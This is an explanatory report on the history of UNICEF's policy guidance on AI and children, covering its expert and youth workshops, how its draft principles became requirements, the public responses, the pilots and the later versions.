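In November 2025 UNICEF, UNESCO, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child and other bodies signed the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. They wrote that most AI tools are still not designed with children in mind, and that the Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children whatever the technology but doesn't address AI directly. They wanted existing guidance consolidated and expanded where needed. Taking a firmer line on industry than UNICEF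 did in 2020, they also asked for safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment to human-like AI and for protection from businesses that make money from children's data and attention.

National policy is harder to judge. The *AI Policy Spotlight report* (2025) from Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office found children "almost entirely absent" from the country's AI policies and laws, although the EU's AI Act, which applies there, refers to their rights. In July 2026 a large coalition of civil society groups made the same complaint about AI policy worldwide in the 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*. But its source for children's absence from national strategies is UNICEF's 2020 review, which doesn't cover strategies written since. The claim may well still be true, but confirming it would require a new count.

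The coalition wrote that there was "no shortage of principles, commitments, or guidance" and asked governments for binding laws, including a requirement for independent proof that a system is safe before it can affect children. Amnesty International was among the signatories. In 2019 UNICEF had criticised the Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty was promoting, for giving children no specific attention.

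UNICEF still argues that timing matters. On 30 June, almost exactly seven years after Vosloo's talk on urgency in New York, UNICEF Canada (2026) published a statement calling this "a decisive moment". The rules for chatbots, at least, are still being written. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) compares six jurisdictions as of May 2026 and reports that few jurisdictions anywhere have adopted measures specific to chatbots. UNICEF wants regulators to act before chatbots harm children.

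## Who was consulted, and what changed as a result?

UNICEF consulted over 200 experts and almost 250 young people before it published the draft guidance in September 2020. Over the same period, its six draft principles became nine requirements. The experts' advice probably explains why UNICEF added requirements on training officials and extending internet access. Other changes are harder to trace to anyone it consulted.

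### Five workshops for experts

| Workshop | Date and length | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 26–27 June 2019, a day and a half | Over 60 experts, including officials from Finland, Sierra Leone and the United Arab Emirates | Adapt the draft principles to children and plan how to apply them |
| Helsinki | 26 November 2019, half a day | Experts from Finland, Norway, Sweden, Estonia, the UK and Turkey | Comment on the draft principles and on the topics and format of the guidance |
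| Cape Town | 13–14 February 2020, two days | Policymakers, practitioners and academics from nine African countries | Identify what stops AI from empowering and protecting children, and what should change |
| São Paulo | 9–10 March 2020, two days | Experts from ten countries in Latin America and the Caribbean | Comment on draft recommendations and principles |
| Bangkok (online) | 26 June 2020, two hours | Experts from Australia, China, Japan, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand | Comment on draft requirements and on examples of how AI affects children |

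By UNICEF's count, the participants came from 39 countries. UNICEF also sent a survey to policymakers and experts who couldn't attend, and received 33 replies, including some from Cameroon, Jamaica and Nepal.

In New York, groups discussed how each draft principle should change for children, then tried to work out what it would take to apply them to cases such as connected toys and social services. Vosloo reported four priorities:

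- Move from principles to practice, by writing child rights into policies, training people who make policy or build AI, and using technical standards to enforce the rules.
- Agree on what the main terms mean, and gather more evidence of how AI affects children.
- Respect children's growing ability to make their own decisions, while collecting as little data about them as possible.
- Involve a wide range of people, including children.

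Participants pointed out that "fairness" and "consent" had no agreed meaning, and that even the definition of a child varied between digital platforms.

Participants in Helsinki included companies such as LEGO and Vodafone, along with the office of the Children's Commissioner for England. UNICEF asked them to consider the draft from the perspective of either government or business. Vosloo noted that much of the feedback from one perspective could easily apply to the other, which may be why the guidance has a single set of requirements for both.

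Participants in Cape Town raised more basic problems. *Leveraging AI in Africa to accelerate progress for children* (Penagos, 2020) cited figures showing that 75 per cent of Africa's population was offline and that women were on average 34 per cent less likely than men to have a smartphone and mobile internet. Many people also distrusted public institutions, so they might refuse to share data with them or to accept decisions made with AI. Ministries tended to work separately, although AI policy involves privacy, employment and digital services.

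Some participants doubted that their governments would see AI for children as a priority. In UNICEF's *How can we build AI that empowers children in Africa?* (2020), Rowena Turinawe of Uganda's National IT Authority said the government's priorities were "infrastructure, food, water, medicine", and that it would need to see how AI could help with its goals. A Rwandan official, Said Rutabayiro Ngoga, wanted clear recommendations on one or two pages, tied to his country's national plan. The draft was more than 40 pages long, although it had a short overview of the recommendations near the end.

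Alex Comninos, a researcher at the think tank Research ICT Africa, warned against using AI as a "quick fix for child protection". Research ICT Africa's *Children and AI* (2020) recounts his example of web filters that search for keywords and can block a child who is looking for advice about abuse. Image-recognition software might be more accurate, but it could still enforce society's values at the expense of the child's rights. UNICEF didn't take up this warning in the draft, which recommended using AI to find abducted children and detect sexual abuse material.

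A complaint similar to Uganda's came up in São Paulo. In UNICEF's *How can we build child-friendly AI in Latin America and the Caribbean?* (2020), Yves Bastos of the technology company Ilhasoft said it was difficult to go straight to AI for children while the region still lacked universal access to good education. Patricia Peña, who runs a Chilean data protection foundation, said Latin America didn't have strong institutions to protect personal data.

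The Bangkok meeting is the hardest to assess because Penagos listed the participants but gave none of their conclusions in her short recap. The participants included Thailand's justice and health ministries and the child protection network ECPAT.

### What the young people said

UNICEF and its local partners held the workshops for young people between January and July 2020. UNICEF's *Adolescent Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written by Shafika Isaacs, lists 153 participants in Chile, 42 in Brazil, 26 in Sweden, 15 in South Africa and 9 in the United States. Chile had the most because the pandemic forced its workshops online, where they could reach all 16 of the country's regions.

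Facilitators explained what AI is, then gave small groups a case to discuss, such as a school security system that recognises faces or a home assistant that might have a duty to report bullying. The groups considered the benefits, the risks and who was responsible. In the face-to-face workshops, participants also wrote their hopes and worries on sticky notes, which helped those who were too shy to speak.

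The young people consulted liked much of what AI could do but didn't want it to replace people, especially for health advice or help with bullying. Many wanted parents to take more responsibility, since parents supply the devices, but some worried that parents would invade their privacy. They expected companies to explain their products better and to consider children who use products meant for adults. One participant in New York wanted to know "how much they know about me".

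Most participants learned about AI at home or from friends instead of at school, and the facilitators thought most knew little about the risks. Some in the Brazilian city of Manaus had never heard of AI. Others had sophisticated objections, such as participants in Chile who worried that biased algorithms would reinforce inequalities of gender, race and class.

Some in Chile and São Paulo also complained that adults often consult young people but don't let them make decisions. To its credit, UNICEF put this complaint first among its ten observations. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs used a less critical message in the headline of *UNICEF gathered young persons' perspectives on artificial intelligence*: "more education is needed".

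The workshops were a reasonable way to find out what worries teenagers, but a poor basis for claims about children in general. Nobody under 12 took part, so UNICEF didn't hear directly from the age group that plays with talking toys. The oldest participants were 19, too old to count as children under the Convention. In the draft, UNICEF reported that children in Johannesburg were particularly worried about losing jobs to automation, and linked this to South Africa's high youth unemployment. That is plausible, but it is based on 15 participants, the only young people UNICEF consulted in Africa.

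### From six principles to nine requirements

UNICEF listed the six draft principles in the New York agenda. All of them survive in some form in the 2020 draft.

| Draft principle, June 2019 | Place in the draft guidance, September 2020 |
|---|---|
| Uphold child rights | The foundation for all nine requirements |
| Prioritise children's development and well-being | Requirement 1: support development and well-being |
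| Protect and nurture children's data agency | Requirement 4: protect data and privacy |
| Ensure transparency, explainability and accountability | Requirement 6, with the same title |
| Prioritise safety, protection and AI literacy | Requirement 5: ensure safety; requirement 8: prepare children for developments in AI |
| Prioritise equity and inclusion | Requirement 2: ensure inclusion; requirement 3: prioritise fairness and non-discrimination |
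| No equivalent | Requirement 7: give governments and businesses knowledge of AI and children's rights |
| No equivalent | Requirement 9: create an enabling environment |

The workshops best explain the two additions. Participants in New York asked for training in child rights, with proper funding and continued support. In Cape Town, Ngoga said that even government officials didn't understand the risks and opportunities of digital technology. UNICEF responded with requirement 7, which recommends training for policymakers, senior managers and developers.

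Requirement 9 covers internet infrastructure, funding, research and international cooperation. Participants in Cape Town had made a strong case for infrastructure, and those in New York had asked for research. UNICEF also advised governments to align AI policy with their national development plans, much as Ngoga had suggested. Moses Otsieno of the Cyber Policy Centre had proposed in Cape Town that ombudsmen or children's commissioners oversee AI, and the draft recommends oversight bodies that can hear appeals. The matches are close enough to suggest that the Cape Town workshop had some influence, though other people may have given UNICEF the same ideas.

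The demand for practical advice in New York also helps to explain why the "principles" were renamed "requirements". Participants in São Paulo were still commenting on "principles", according to Penagos, but the new name was in use by the Bangkok meeting three months later. It also suited UNICEF's aim of not adding to the existing sets of principles.

The split between safety and AI literacy makes sense. It was awkward to cover both in one principle because safety depends largely on the companies that make AI systems, while literacy is mainly a job for schools. No request for the split appears in the recaps, but the Cape Town participants wanted AI literacy taught before higher education, and most of the teenagers weren't learning about AI at school.

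The recaps don't include UNICEF's reason for moving child rights to the foundation. The most likely reason is that privacy and safety are children's rights, so "uphold child rights" didn't belong beside them as a separate item.

They also do not explain why UNICEF separated fairness from inclusion. UNICEF noted in the draft that existing AI principles had converged on themes such as privacy, safety, transparency, and fairness and non-discrimination. Giving fairness its own requirement brought the guidance closer to that common vocabulary. UNICEF also brought it closer by replacing "data agency", meaning children's control over their own data, with "data and privacy" in the title of requirement 4. Data agency became one of the recommendations under that requirement.

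These recaps condense longer workshop reports, which UNICEF also published, so a point missing from a recap may still have come up at a workshop. But it is fairly clear that UNICEF rearranged its original ideas and added to them, and that the consultation didn't lead it to abandon any.

### Companies, Asia and the missing parents

Large technology companies attended the consultations but had no visible role in writing the draft. UNICEF listed Facebook, Google and Microsoft as participants in New York, where Michael Karimian of Microsoft gave a short talk on the industry's view. Facebook, Google and the software company SAP attended in São Paulo. No one from Facebook, Google or Microsoft was among the authors, advisory board members or reviewers whom UNICEF thanked in 2020.

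Keeping that distance was probably sensible, since these companies know how their products work but have an interest in weak rules. However, UNICEF's recaps attribute no views to the companies, so outsiders can't tell what they asked for or whether they got it.

Two days after the Helsinki workshop, Vosloo presented the draft principles at a session of the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin. Karuna Nain of Facebook, one of the commentators, described how the company used AI to find images of child nudity and to detect adults making inappropriate contact with minors. Vosloo later praised Facebook for using algorithms for what they do well and bringing in people where needed.

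An audience member from the IEEE then asked whether Facebook treated children's data differently and whether it cleared teenagers' profiles when they became adults. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, Nain said that Facebook didn't allow children under 13, relied on the age that users gave, and stored data from its Messenger Kids app separately. The session was running out of time, and she didn't say whether Facebook cleared the profiles.

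The workshop for Asia came last, probably because of the pandemic, although Vosloo had mentioned Asia first in Berlin when he listed the regions where UNICEF would hold its next workshops. It was a two-hour call less than three months before the draft came out, and by then the other four workshops had already shaped the text. None of the young people's workshops took place in Asia. South Asia and the Middle East had no expert workshop of their own, although speakers from India and the United Arab Emirates had gone to New York.

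Parents and teachers were also largely missing. One group in New York discussed how to engage them, but UNICEF held no workshop for them, even though the teenagers kept saying how much parents mattered.

### How people responded to the draft

UNICEF invited anyone to comment on the draft until 16 October 2020. UNICEF's *AI policy guidance* (2021), a summary of the replies, reports "many dozens" of responses and calls them overwhelmingly positive. It gives no exact number and doesn't name the people it quotes.

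Respondents wanted UNICEF to do more for parents and teachers, including short courses on data and consent. They asked for specific recommendations on very young children, children with disabilities and victims of violence. They also wanted children to help make decisions instead of just "being heard". Some of the teenagers had said something similar.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US think tank, published an account of its own reply, so readers can check part of UNICEF's summary against it. FPF asked UNICEF to allow for how much childhood varies between countries and to address the particular problems of marginalised children. It also wanted more tools for putting the requirements into practice and more recognition that children can take an active part in developing AI. Most of this appears in UNICEF's summary in some form. But FPF had attended the New York workshop and broadly supported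 the project, so its reply was unlikely to be the hardest to summarise.

UNICEF's summary mentions none of the objections the Leiden scholars raised in their reply about AI's benefits, its inevitability or the power of industry. UNICEF didn't have to agree with them, but leaving them out made the response look more uniformly favourable than it was. Publishing the replies in full, with the respondents' permission, would have let readers judge for themselves.

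### Pilots, Scotland and later versions

UNICEF also invited governments and companies to try out the draft and published eight case studies of the results. Vosloo and Penagos named the fashion retailer H&M, the Finnish start-up SomeBuddy and the Nigerian start-up Imìsí 3D among the participants.

Imìsí 3D was developing AutismVR, a virtual reality game that uses AI to help families and teachers understand autistic children. According to UNICEF's *How to design AI for children*, the company tested the game with autistic children and their caregivers, often with a parent helping the child give feedback, and improved it as a result. In another pilot, children in Japan, Uganda and Greece tested a robot called Haru. Both pilots are useful examples of the participation UNICEF recommends, but they show little about how a reluctant company would respond, because the organisations had volunteered.

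Scotland went further in March 2021, when its government formally adopted the guidance, then still a draft, in its national AI strategy. Vosloo told UN News that this happened partly because the government had adopted the Convention into law. The Scottish Parliament had passed a bill to do so, but the law didn't take effect until 2024. At the Global Forum, UNICEF reported that the government was working with Saidot, a Finnish AI governance company, on a way to assess how AI systems affect children's rights.

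UNICEF launched the second version at the same event, on 30 November 2021. It incorporated comments from the public consultation. UNICEF also produced separate AI guides for parents and teenagers that year, which partly met the respondents' requests.

The third version came out in 2025 and has ten requirements. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* attributes the update to generative AI, children's growing use of AI and changes in how governments regulate it. The new version adds material on AI companions, AI-generated sexual abuse images, child labour in the AI supply chain and the use of AI in armed conflict.

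Regulation, oversight and compliance are now the first requirement. In 2020, UNICEF covered new laws and oversight bodies only in recommendations under transparency and accountability. There is no longer a separate requirement on knowledge for governments and businesses, which had drawn heavily on the New York workshop. This time UNICEF also drew on the views of parents, through a study of children and caregivers in twelve countries.
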